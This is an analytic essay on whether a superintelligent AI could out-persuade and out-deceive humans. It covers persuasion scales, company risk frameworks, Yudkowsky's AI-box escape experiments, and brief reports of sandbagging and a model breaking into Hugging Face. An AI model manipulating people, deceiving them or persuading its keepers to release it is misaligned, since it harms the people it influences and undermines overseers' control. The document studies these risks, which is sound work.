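# Whether superintelligent AI could exceed human capacities for persuasion and deception

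## What it would mean to exceed human persuasion and deception

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication. Writers on AI risk mostly use the word broadly, to include manipulation and deception. People vary greatly in how persuasive they are. Almost anyone can talk a friend into seeing a film, a good salesperson can routinely persuade strangers, and a few politicians, diplomats and spies have changed the course of wars. A superintelligence, meaning an AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, would presumably be good at persuasion too. Whether it could influence or deceive people in ways no human ever has is disputed.

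Those who think superintelligent AI could exceed human persuasion and deception expect it to find approaches that nobody has thought of. Those who doubt it reply that the AI would still have to work through words, sounds and pictures, with incomplete knowledge of its listeners, and that listeners can stop listening. The answer matters a good deal because a system without a body can affect the physical world in only a few ways, and getting people to act for it is one of them.

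The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea an early and influential form in *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists "social manipulation" among the capabilities that would give an AI strategic power over humans. One use he had in mind was an AI persuading its keepers to release it, a scenario people had already acted out in AI-box experiments. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would become capable of superhuman persuasion well before it reached superhuman general intelligence. Bostrom was writing about machines already far more capable than humans, whereas Altman's prediction implies that superhuman persuasion could appear in an otherwise fairly ordinary system.

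### One donation, three methods

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion in the narrow sense as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. For example, a fundraiser who wants twenty pounds from a householder for a children's charity can explain what a course of treatment costs, how many the charity paid for last year and where to find its accounts. All of this is true, and the householder can check it, argue with it or shut the door.

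She could also say almost nothing about the treatment. She holds up a photograph, mentions that the neighbours have all given, and waits in silence until refusing feels shameful. Everything she has said is true, but people give because they are uncomfortable, and they would be just as uncomfortable if the charity were useless. This is manipulation, which is influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of giving reasons the person could inspect.

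Or she invents a sick six-year-old who lives three streets away. This is deception, which means causing someone to hold a false belief to get a result. The householder's judgement may be sound, since giving twenty pounds would be sensible if there really were a sick child nearby. The only fault is in the information the householder is reasoning from.

A rough way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the householder would still be willing to give after learning exactly how the fundraiser got the gift. They would if the fundraiser had used facts, but not if the fundraiser had invented a child. Guilt is harder to judge, because some people would feel cheated and others would decide that they ought to have given anyway.

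The borders between these categories are blurry. Simon ties manipulation to deception, which leaves the silent fundraiser without a category, so the wider definition seems more useful. A fundraiser who quotes only the charity's three good years out of ten tells no lies, but she gives the householder a false belief about the charity, so she has deceived him under the definition above. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, loosely groups this kind of selective truth with lying and emotional pressure. The group also includes changing what people think *others* believe, which can be self-fulfilling. For example, a general who becomes convinced that all the other generals support a coup now has a reason to support it. Linch leaves out unskilled coercion and unskilled bribery. A robot can change someone's behaviour by pointing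 a gun at them, without any talent for influence.

### Skill, quantity and new methods

A system could exceed humans by being more skilled at methods people already use. It would read the other side better, time its concessions better and choose better arguments, and an experienced diplomat reading the transcript would recognise every move. Linch has roughly this in mind, giving as central examples AIs substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. Such a system would not need cognitive exploits, which are inputs that, by analogy with software exploits, make a person act without exercising ordinary judgement.

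An AI system may need very little skill to exceed humans in the quantity and speed of its persuasion. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, give the example of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot originally built by Microsoft, which had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. No human has held private conversations with so many people. Burtell and Woodside point out that new opinions have usually had to spread from person to person. A system that can speak to millions directly could skip this process, and opinion might then shift quickly on a large scale.

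The remaining possibility is a method with no precedent in the human record. It could be dramatic, such as a cognitive exploit, or as dull as releasing information in an order nobody had thought to try. A new method could also be almost useless, such as a pattern of sounds that would make one listener in fifty very slightly more agreeable.

A system could do well on one of these counts and badly on the rest. An AI might out-negotiate every diplomat using methods they would recognise, but need so much computing power that only one copy can run. It would have superhuman skill, but no advantage in quantity and no new methods. A chatbot that persuades as well as an average salesperson but talks to a hundred million customers at once would be superhuman only in quantity. Evidence about one kind of superiority therefore does not carry over to another. For example, machines already hold conversations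 on a mass scale, but this tells us almost nothing about whether there are undiscovered methods that a sufficiently intelligent system could find.

### Better than whom?

"Superhuman" also depends on which humans are doing the comparing. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, sets out four tiers and calls them crude:

- the median human;
- the median professional at the job in question, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating;
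- the peak human level, with Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, Bill Clinton in face-to-face political talk and the top comedians at comedy among the examples;
- genuinely superhuman persuasion, meaning meaningfully better than the peak in several important dimensions.

The peak examples each excelled at a particular kind of persuasion. Kissinger was not a leading comedian, and no single person is the best at every kind. An AI could therefore match the best humans at one kind of persuasion while remaining mediocre at another, which is presumably why Linch requires superiority in several dimensions before using the word "superhuman".

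The best individual humans may be too low a standard, particularly for deception. An intelligence service can put forgers, radio operators, analysts and agents to work on a single false story for years. It can feed the story to an opponent through several channels at once and watch the opponent's reactions to learn whether the opponent believes it. An AI that outdid every con artist in history might still fall short of that. But an AI that runs as thousands of cooperating copies is itself more like an organisation than a person, so comparing it with the best individual would overstate its ability.

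A different scale, with five levels, gives more room to the top of the range.

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Persuades people of some things, such as a well-supported idea that it is explaining, but less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesperson |
| 2. Ordinary human | Does about as well as a friend or relative with a strong wish to get their way, or a car dealership's top seller |
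| 3. Charismatic leader | Matches the most persuasive people in history, and can lead someone to devote their life to a new cause |
| 4. Hypnotic | Has a much stronger effect than the most persuasive humans, though still a bounded one |
| 5. Arbitrary control | Makes a person do anything the human body is capable of |

The fourth level has two versions. In one, the system persuades each person about as well as a great leader could, but does so with a very large number of people at once, tailoring its approach to each while pursuing a common goal. In the other, it gets individuals to do some things they would never normally do, by means that look incomprehensible or spooky. The first version applies a known level of skill to more people, while the second would probably need new methods, so someone could consistently think the first likely and the second impossible. The scale also has no obvious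 place for a system that is only as persuasive as an average salesperson but has a hundred million customers. Linch's superhuman tier begins just above level 3 and requires nothing from level 5.

Arguments about superhuman persuasion still often assume level 5, where an AI could convince anyone of anything. This is a bad test because no human has come close to passing it, including those who founded religions and led revolutions, so a system could be far more persuasive than all of them and still fail. A sceptic who says that no ten words could make them kill themselves is very likely right, but has only argued against level 5. The test also gets the persuader's task wrong. Someone with a practical goal usually needs to persuade anyone who has the password, or enough voters to win, rather than make one particular person accept a particular absurdity. They can also choose whom to approach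 and when, and make each request look small.

### Ability, disposition and effect

A system's ability to persuade or deceive is separate from its disposition to do so, and both are separate from what happens in the world. Google DeepMind (2026) tests manipulation by measuring both efficacy (how well attempts work) and propensity (how readily the model makes them). Its researchers record participants' attitudes, randomly assign them to an AI with explicit steering, an AI with non-explicit steering or a comparison without AI, and then measure their attitudes again, along with their behaviour. A model that seldom manipulates on its own initiative is still a concern if it is very good at manipulation and a user can simply tell it to manipulate, whereas a model that tries constantly and fails is more of a nuisance.

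Influence can also be unintended. In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language. While talking to it, Lemoine came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, which Google had not intended. Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users, and they use this case to explain why their definition does not require intent. Deception is harder to define without intent, since "in order to get a result" implies an aim. For a machine, it is probably enough that the false belief helps the system achieve whatever its training or instructions have it pursue. This standard can be applied without settling whether the system has intentions in the human sense.

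Linch rates present systems between the professional and the peak human level in laboratory settings, but only between the median person and the median professional in real-world settings. Part of the gap arises because the laboratory results mostly concern attitude change within one text conversation, while the real-world estimate also has to cover long relationships and movement building. Simon adds that persuading people is easier than getting their attention in the first place. A high score in an experiment is thus weak evidence of influence over a society. Limited influence in the real world is also weak evidence that a system lacks the ability to manipulate people, since developers train their models not to do so and a system could have an ability it hardly ever shows.

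### Where AI developers have drawn the line

Some AI companies have had to turn these distinctions into rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to decide which capabilities need special safeguards, originally included persuasion as a risk category. The most severe threshold, "Critical", was content persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interest, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. That is uncomfortably close to the test of being able to convince anyone of anything, and a system much more persuasive than Clinton or Zhou Enlai could have stayed below it.

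The lower levels did have some practical effect. OpenAI rated its model GPT-4o borderline medium risk for persuasion and low risk in every other category. The highest category rating set the overall score, so persuasion alone made GPT-4o a medium-risk model.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories it tracks. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability if the risk from it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement qualified. OpenAI also started a second list for risks that need more research, such as sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but did not include persuasion. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying,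 and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue. thezvi accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

By contrast, five months later Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. A company representative told Axios, for *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), that the company had developed new evaluations for this. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", reasonably resulting in additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "additional" as relative to a world without generative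 AI, so the threshold involves no comparison with the best human persuaders. A moderately skilled model could reach it if enough people used it in a high-stakes setting, while a highly persuasive model might not if it had no way to do serious harm.

Both companies seem to have noticed that persuasion tends to do harm slowly. OpenAI's announcement does not specify which of the five criteria persuasion fails, but the most likely is "instantaneous or irremediable", since opinions usually take time to change and can change back. Google likewise notes that harm from manipulation would come more slowly and that social defences against it are viable. It takes this as a reason to avoid very costly security around such models, but keeps the threshold. That looks like the better inference, because slow harm allows more time to respond only if someone is measuring it.

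Google and OpenAI still treated persuasion differently in 2026. Google kept its threshold in version 3.1 of its framework, published in April, but still called it exploratory and warned that it might change substantially. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its own framework, most of which dates to December 2023. OpenAI was doing so because one of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, Astra, seemed to be reaching the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out plans for monitoring, alignment and security, but none for persuasion. OpenAI was still applying the Preparedness Framework when it released Astra in September, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

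The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach to Google's. It names four risks that providers must always assess, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and loss of control. A company that follows the code has to examine its models for manipulation even if its own framework has no such category.

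## The argument that a superintelligence would find methods nobody has recorded

An AI could cross the thresholds in these frameworks using methods that any good salesperson would recognise. A bolder claim is that a superintelligence would influence people in ways that appear nowhere in the human record. Much of the reasoning behind it comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is one of the best-known writers on the dangers of advanced AI. The argument has four premises:

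1. Human behaviour is a rich domain, and people have searched only part of it for ways to influence each other.
2. A far more capable mind would search more of it, and search it better.
3. The part that nobody has searched contains stronger methods than the known ones.
4. An AI could deliver those methods through the channels available to it.

The conclusion needs all four premises to be true. Someone who thinks each premise is 80% likely, given that the earlier ones are true, should give the argument only about a 41% chance of being right. Three of the premises concern whether there are unrecorded methods to find. The premise about delivery is disputed separately, because even if such a method exists, narrow channels and slow feedback might prevent an AI from developing or using it.

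### Rich domains and uncontainable minds

A domain is rich when it has too many possible strategies for people to search and no known rule that limits what someone could achieve in it. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because anyone can learn the right reply to every move. Yudkowsky points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015) that even a perfect player can therefore only draw against a human who knows the basics. Chess is rich for a human player even though its rules fit on a page. Human behaviour looks richer still, because nobody has a complete list of its rules. For the same reason, almost any real situation may turn out to be rich. For example, a tic-tac-toe player could do something no theory of the game covers, such as paying a bystander to punch the opponent.

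Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot make sharp predictions about what it can do there. One of his examples is a top chess program, which is uncontainable to a novice at chess but not in its physical actions. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows it will not reach out and knock the board over.

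An agent is *strongly* uncontainable when it knows facts that people do not, and can use them to make plans that people would not recognise as good even if they saw them in advance. Yudkowsky imagines somebody in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They might well think of running river water over nearby surfaces. But they would not understand a drawing of an air conditioner, because they do not know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. Similarly, a security officer might read the message that will make him hand over a password next week and see nothing dangerous in it.

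The air conditioner example supports the argument less than it first appears to. People in the twentieth century had the same kind of brain as people in the eleventh, but they knew far more because of centuries of experiments with gases, engines and electricity. The example shows that unknown facts can make a surprising method possible, but not that thinking harder would have revealed those facts. An AI that had read everything ever written about people might notice patterns that no human reader has noticed, but the important facts might not be in anything it had read.

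### How much is left to find

The premise is interesting only if people have left whole types of approach untried. That is much harder to establish than the fact that they have tried very few of the possible messages. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 messages of a hundred words, but nearly all of them are gibberish, and a search a billion times larger than the human one would still miss almost all of them. Priests, advertisers and confidence tricksters have worked on persuasion and deception for thousands of years with strong incentives to succeed, though they have mostly copied each other, and few of them kept careful records of what worked.

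Long practice does not always exhaust a domain. People had played Go for well over two thousand years when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Some of its moves struck the professionals who were watching as creative and novel, according to Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*

Since no one can search 10^400 messages by brute force, a persuader needs a good model of people to know where to look. There is some evidence that better thinking helps. Sotala describes the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest with questions such as whether Robert Mugabe would stop being president of Zimbabwe by a certain date. The best participants, called superforecasters, outperformed professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants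 were 100 days ahead. But Sotala also cites an estimate that human mental simulations usually stop at around three causal factors and six steps. A machine could track thousands, so it would probably do better.

A better search might still find only slightly better methods. If methods of persuasion vary in strength along a bell curve, as people's heights do, and humans have sampled a million of them at random, the best of those will be about five standard deviations above the average. An AI that samples a million times as many will find one about seven standard deviations above the average, which is a real but modest improvement. If strengths are instead spread more like wealth, with a few enormous values, so that a method twice as strong is only four times as rare, the same AI should find a method about a thousand times stronger than the human best. A capable mind would not search at random,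 but its results would still depend on how strengths are distributed, and nobody knows the distribution for persuasion.

Some tasks also leave less room for improvement than others. A fundraiser who already gets donations from nine householders in ten cannot do much better by any method, but someone who persuades only one head of state in a thousand to resign could do much better.

### Unpredictable does not mean unlimited

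Being unable to predict what a superintelligence would do does not mean that it could do anything. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, from a website where Yudkowsky published many of these ideas, makes the narrower claim that strong uncontainability may mean people cannot readily put low upper bounds on an AI's success. This is a fact about human ignorance, and having no proof of a limit is not evidence that the limit is far away. A novice playing a grandmaster who has only a king left cannot predict the king's next move, but can be certain of not being checkmated, because a lone king cannot deliver checkmate.

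Unpredictability is not a sign of superior ability. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI could keep surprising humans by searching a part of a rich domain that they find difficult, even if it were less competent than them overall.

Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that a novice cannot predict a grandmaster's moves in an ordinary game but can confidently predict the result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how someone might infer an agent's goal from the consequences of its past actions, then expect similar consequences without knowing what the agent will do next. On this view, people can expect a superintelligence to get its way without knowing how. However, the novice's confidence rests on a long record of strong players beating weak ones, and there is no such record of minds far above the human level persuading humans.

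Some limits also apply however intelligent the agent is. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the errors in a forecast grow tenfold every three days, measuring today's weather ten times more accurately adds only three days of useful forecast, and measuring it a million times more accurately adds eighteen. Unlimited computing power would not change this, because the errors come from the measurements. Individual neurons can behave chaotically, although nobody knows whether the brain as a whole mostly does. Sotala quotes the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that limits on prediction fundamentally limit intelligent decisions. Sotala agrees that the limits are real but sees no reason to think humans are close to them.

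How much chaos limits persuasion depends largely on the timescale. Someone in a conversation does not need to forecast the other person's behaviour a month ahead, because they can say something, watch the reaction and adjust. Chaos is a bigger obstacle to a plot that depends on a long chain of people reacting in the right way, with no chance to correct it. In a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which Sotala also discusses, experts did no better than newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. A superintelligence that is extraordinarily good in conversation therefore seems more plausible than one whose five-year schemes go exactly as planned.

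### Could anything count against the argument?

A sceptic who asks for an example of an unrecorded method can never get one, because any method a human can describe is already in the human record. If nobody can think of one, that is what we would expect if the argument were right. The wider debate about AI risk has a similar problem, in that neither side has offered the other much that it could check. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares expect a superintelligence to use "weird technology we didn't even think was possible", as quoted in The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* (2025). The roboticist Rodney Brooks told the magazine that their account of how the world might end was "crap", mainly because nobody knows how to build such a machine.

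The argument could still be right even if its supporters cannot describe the methods, just as nobody in the eleventh century could have described air conditioning. But it fits every possible observation, so it gives no guidance on how likely its conclusion is. Its supporters could fix this by saying what they expect to see before superintelligence arrives. For example, they could predict that as AI systems become more capable, a growing share of their success at changing minds will come from techniques that researchers cannot classify. If systems that far surpass humans in science still persuade people mainly with facts and flattery, it would become harder to believe that much stronger methods remain undiscovered.

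### The AI-box experiments

People kept telling Yudkowsky that the makers of a dangerous AI could keep it on a sealed computer and talk to it through a text terminal. He replied that the AI would persuade its makers to let it out. Some of these sceptics said they could not imagine any words that would make them release it, so in 2002 he offered to demonstrate by playing the AI himself.

The two players talk in a private text chat for at least two hours, and the AI wins if the other player, the gatekeeper, voluntarily decides to release it. Yudkowsky wrote down the rules after the second game. The person playing the AI may not use real bribes or threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released does not count. Gatekeepers have to keep talking, but they can resist however they like, including by being illogical or dropping out of character. They cannot consult friends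 or a committee. The AI player also decides the results of any tests within the story, so a gatekeeper who asks for a cure for cancer cannot then claim that it killed the patients.

Yudkowsky won the first two games, in March and July 2002, for stakes of $10 and $20. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) he reported three more, played after people who were mostly just curious began offering him thousands of dollars. He won the first of these, lost the next two and then stopped, because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose. The gatekeeper he beat in these later games had intended not to care about the money, and still supported boxing AIs afterwards. The Spectator's account mentions the early wins but not the later losses, and wrongly describes the two-hour minimum as the AI's time limit.

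Other players have had mixed results. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports another win for the AI. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI.

Tuxedage then lost two games as the AI, each against a gatekeeper who paid $300 to play and agreed to pay another $750 if the AI won. According to *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage had put the AI's chances of winning at 90% and 85%, while the gatekeepers had put them at 2% and under 1%. Both gatekeepers said afterwards that they had come close to losing. One of them, Alexei, concluded that his failure to think of a persuasive argument had been a terrible guide to whether one would work on him. Yudkowsky similarly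 argues that someone who cannot think of an argument that would convince them has only searched and not found one yet.

That is a good reply to anyone who says "nobody could talk me into it", but it is not evidence of new methods. Neither player may reveal anything about a game except its outcome, unless both agree. Yudkowsky defends this rule on the grounds that sceptics would otherwise read the winning argument and decide that it would not have worked on them. The rule also stops everyone else from learning what did work. Tuxedage refuses to release logs at any price. Yudkowsky's only hint is that he used no especially clever trick and "just did it the hard way", which sounds like skill at known methods.

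Surprise may have helped. Tuxedage's other opponent, who stayed anonymous, described "a very major and creative exploit" that forced them to take the discussion personally. They spotted it just in time, and thought they might well have given in if they hadn't read Tuxedage's published accounts of earlier games. If this is typical, methods of influence become less effective once people hear about them, and an unrecorded method would have an advantage the first few times an AI used it.

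A human player's wins are better evidence about a superintelligence than a human player's losses. If a human can sometimes talk their way out, a far more capable AI should manage it at least as often in the same game, but a human's defeat sets no limit on what the AI could do. The game also differs from real guard duty. Releasing an imaginary AI costs a gatekeeper a few dollars, and someone who plays the part sincerely could decide that the character has made a good case. Yudkowsky's two defeats came when the stakes were high, which suggests that stakes affect the outcome. A real guard could also think about it overnight and ask some other smart people, as one commenter on the frustrated player's post proposed. A real AI, however, could offer real money or a real cure. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right.

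### Mathematics as an analogy

In 2026 AI systems found methods that people had missed, though in mathematics rather than persuasion. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard method of approximation is NP-hard (roughly, too hard for any fast algorithm). Experts had been working on this problem. Three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result as rumours of an AI proof spread, as Quanta Magazine reported in *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Another, Aaronson's wife Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" (a way of encoding information) and called it "alien craziness". She also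 thought that a proof using a more natural code might still exist.

This comes close to strong uncontainability. Moshkovitz had the whole solution but could not read it without help from an AI, and the day after the release apparently no human understood it. People could still be fairly sure that it was correct, because it came with a certificate for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Similarly, the eleventh-century householder could not understand the air conditioner but could switch it on and feel the cold air. In November Anthropic models produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with 17.4 million lines of Lean code, which Aaronson (2026) discussed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. In mathematics, then, people had searched only part of the domain, AI could search it better, and the rest held stronger methods.

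The size of the improvements varied enormously. One of the October results beat a speed barrier that had stood since the 1960s for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. It replaced a factor of log n in the running time with log n to the power of roughly 0.9999999999999. For a million data points, that saves less than one part in a billion, so the method was practically worthless. Seven weeks later OpenAI reduced the factor to about the square root of log n, which makes the method roughly four times faster for a million points if other factors stay the same. It also proved that no method of the same general kind can do substantially better, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. On the same evening OpenAI released a proof that its October method for multiplying large matrices is essentially the fastest possible. The AI systems that found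 better methods also found limits on further improvement, but nobody can yet prove such a limit for persuasion, whether high or low.

It is unclear whether inventiveness in mathematics would carry over to influencing people, and nobody seems to have studied this. Aaronson thought that the events of November looked like the start of an AI singularity and hoped it would "merely" be one for hard mathematical problems. The main reason to expect a difference is that a computer can check mathematics, while only people can show whether a persuasive message works. In mathematics, an AI can try a million constructions and build on whatever passes without involving anyone else. The mathematical results are therefore good evidence that a superintelligence would search better than humans wherever it can easily test its ideas, but much weaker evidence that there are powerful undiscovered ways to influence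 people.

Human expertise shows a similar divide. Sotala reproduces a 1992 comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau. Mathematicians, chess masters, weather forecasters and livestock judges are among those who perform well. Clinical psychologists, parole officers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts are among those who perform badly, and their jobs mostly involve judging people. Perhaps they rarely learn whether they were right, or perhaps people are too unpredictable. A superintelligence would be more likely to overcome a lack of feedback than inherent unpredictability.

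The divide can also move. Weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork and intuition until meteorologists developed a proper theory, and predicting individual people may be starting to change in the same way. In a 2015 study that Sotala cites, software judged people's personalities from their Facebook likes slightly more accurately than their friends did. This is far from a new method of influence, but the software had limited data and not much intelligence, so a more capable system could probably learn more from the same likes.

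## The objection that invention is limited by the tools at hand

Even if powerful methods of influence remain undiscovered, an AI would have to discover and use them with whatever tools it has. Sceptics have three separate reasons for thinking that this would hold it back, and they often run them together:

- The channel claim: a mind that has only text can do only what text can do.
- The imagination claim: inventors recombine the tools they know, so a deceiver's ideas follow the technology of the day.
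- The feedback claim: a persuader has to learn new methods from trials on people, and these trials are slow, give noisy results and may alert the target.

An AI could escape one of these limits and still face another. A video link and a bank account, for example, would give it more ways to influence people, but it could still have no way to learn which of its new ideas work.

The economist Bryan Caplan and the web developer Maciej Cegłowski have argued for something close to the channel claim. The feedback claim combines remarks by several people, none of whom makes every part of it. The imagination claim is also a reconstruction. Nobody seems to have defended it in quite this form, but a sceptic needs something like it to expect people to recognise an AI's tricks.

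### Ten words and half a chess set

Caplan said he was confident that the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not construct ten words that would make him kill himself, adding, "Words don't work that way." His test is extreme, but his general claim about words is easy to check. Many parents would risk their lives by running into a burning building if they heard the ten words "Your house is on fire and your daughter is inside," and the neighbour who shouted them would need no skill.

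Those words work because the parent already loves the child and has no time to check. Ten words can redirect an existing desire, though Caplan is probably right that they cannot create one. A persuader who chooses the moment has plenty of desires to work with.

The amount of information a message can carry also limits how closely a persuader can fit it to its listener. Ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 carry at most about 133 bits, and a two-hour conversation at 40 words a minute carries at most about 64,000. The limit does not apply to the size of the effect, since a general can launch an attack with a one-bit yes or no if the staff have already planned it.

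The flow of information back to the AI may matter more. Two computers can show the same picture while one runs Windows and the other Linux, and an attack on one will usually fail on the other. A persuader who sees only someone's typed replies has similar difficulty telling which methods would work. Offering someone a million pounds requires very little knowledge of them, but a cognitive exploit might require a great deal. A narrow channel is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt exotic methods than to doubt bribery or flattery.

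In another illustration, a superhuman chess program starts with only half its pieces and loses to a mediocre player, as it probably would. By the usual count, where a pawn is worth one point and a queen nine, each side starts with 39 points, so losing half of them is slightly worse than losing two queens. But strong programs can give up a knight at the start and still beat good players, so skill can make up for some missing material. The example does not show whether having only text is more like losing a knight or losing half the pieces. An AI might also be able to gain more tools, for example by hiring people, whereas a chess player cannot bring in extra pieces from outside the game.

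### Hawking's cat

In *Superintelligence*, a talk to web developers, Cegłowski (2016) asked how Stephen Hawking would get his cat into a cat carrier. Hawking was vastly more intelligent than the cat and could have studied feline motivation his whole career, but he still could not have talked it into the carrier. Cegłowski anticipated the complaint that this was unfair because Hawking was disabled. He replied that an AI would start out on a server with no body, so it too "would have to talk to people to get what it wants".

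People sometimes tell this story about Einstein, but Cegłowski used Einstein's cat to make a different point. Einstein was strong enough to pick the cat up, so he would have resorted to force, and the cat could have done fairly well in the struggle. The Hawking version still circulates, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeated it approvingly in June.

Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to put the cat in the carrier. MIRI adds that the AI could trade shares, make phone calls, rent computers and copy its own code to them. With enough time, it could even train the cat with rewards. Humans are easier than cats to persuade through text, because they act on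 abstract ideas and chains of reasoning.

Cegłowski also suggested that a much more intelligent entity might be no better at thinking like a human than humans are at thinking like cats. This objection is more interesting, but the comparison is weak. AI systems learn from billions of pages that people have written about what they want and fear, and cats have left no such account for humans to learn from. Cegłowski also does not help his case by describing himself as "an incredibly persuadable person" who, after listening to a late-night radio show, drove home through the forest convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him.

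The channel claim is strongest for an AI on a sealed computer with one text terminal. It cannot hire anyone until it has persuaded somebody to pass on a message. For an AI with internet access and some money, the claim is still true but rules out very little, because the AI can place orders, hire people and run software by sending text.

### The device in the Great Seal

The imagination claim is easier to test on a real deception. In August 1945 a delegation from a Soviet youth organisation gave the American ambassador in Moscow, Averell Harriman, a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States as a gesture of friendship. Seven years later Joseph Bezjian, a State Department security technician, found a microphone inside the carving, which was then hanging in the library of Spaso House, the ambassador's residence.

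The Soviets probably did not listen for all or most of those seven years, though many accounts say they did. According to *“The Thing” and I*, a history from the US National Security Agency, nobody has established when the device began to work. The carving probably spent several years in storage. The State Department's security service estimates that the device entered the residence just before a new ambassador arrived in 1949, which would mean about three years of listening.

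The device was a copper cylinder about an inch across, with a silver-plated interior, a nine-inch antenna and a very thin metal membrane over one end. It had no battery or wires. To listen, Soviet operators aimed a radio beam at it from outside the building. The cylinder resonated at the frequency of the beam, much as a bottle sounds a particular note when someone blows across the top, and the antenna sent some of the energy back out. Voices in the room made the membrane vibrate, which changed the cylinder's capacitance (its ability to store electric charge) and therefore the strength of the returning signal. A receiver could turn that signal back into speech. The FBI (1952) cited a calculation by the Naval Research Laboratory that a one-watt transmitter would work from 591 feet away with no obstructions, though walls would sharply reduce the range.

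American officials suspected that the Soviets were listening. George Kennan, who became ambassador in 1952, was used to assuming that most rooms in Moscow were bugged, and ASIS International's *A Trojan Seal* (2010) describes how he asked for repeated technical inspections. They found nothing. Security staff had also found nothing when they ran a metal detector over the carving in 1951, though it is unclear what the carving contained at the time. The device was "virtually impossible to detect" when the radio beam was off, according to the NSA's *Cold War* (2021).

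The searchers also revealed that they were looking. In 1951 an American officer picked up a conversation from the ambassador's office on a radio receiver, and sent an assistant to walk around the room saying "This is the north corner, this is the east corner". The signal quickly disappeared. The following year Bezjian moved into Spaso House posing as a guest and had his equipment brought in separately. Kennan then dictated a fake secret memo while Bezjian listened for a signal from the attic. Once Bezjian entered the library with his receiver, he took about four minutes to confirm that the signal came from the carving.

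### An unforeseen use of known physics

Every ingredient of the device already existed. *The Great Seal Bug* (Reuvers and Simons, 2015) traces the resonant cavity microphone to Winfield Koch of the American company RCA, whose 1941 patent has a priority date of 1938. Radar engineers were familiar with resonant cavities. Léon Theremin, who designed the Soviet device, is best known for an electronic instrument played without touch. The player's hand changes the capacitance of a circuit and so the pitch of the note. In the Great Seal, a voice changed the capacitance of a cylinder, so Theremin was arguably reusing the same principle.

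Theremin may also have known about Koch's work, because RCA had manufactured his instrument and he did not leave the United States until 1938. Reuvers and Simons doubt it, since he connected the antenna in a more difficult way than Koch's patent does. If they are right, two inventors with similar tools reached similar ideas independently. Britain may have been close behind. A British engineer who searched the British embassy in Moscow in 1951 found no microphone but reported strong radio signals. The British suspected that the Soviets were experimenting with some kind of resonance device, because Britain was doing the same.

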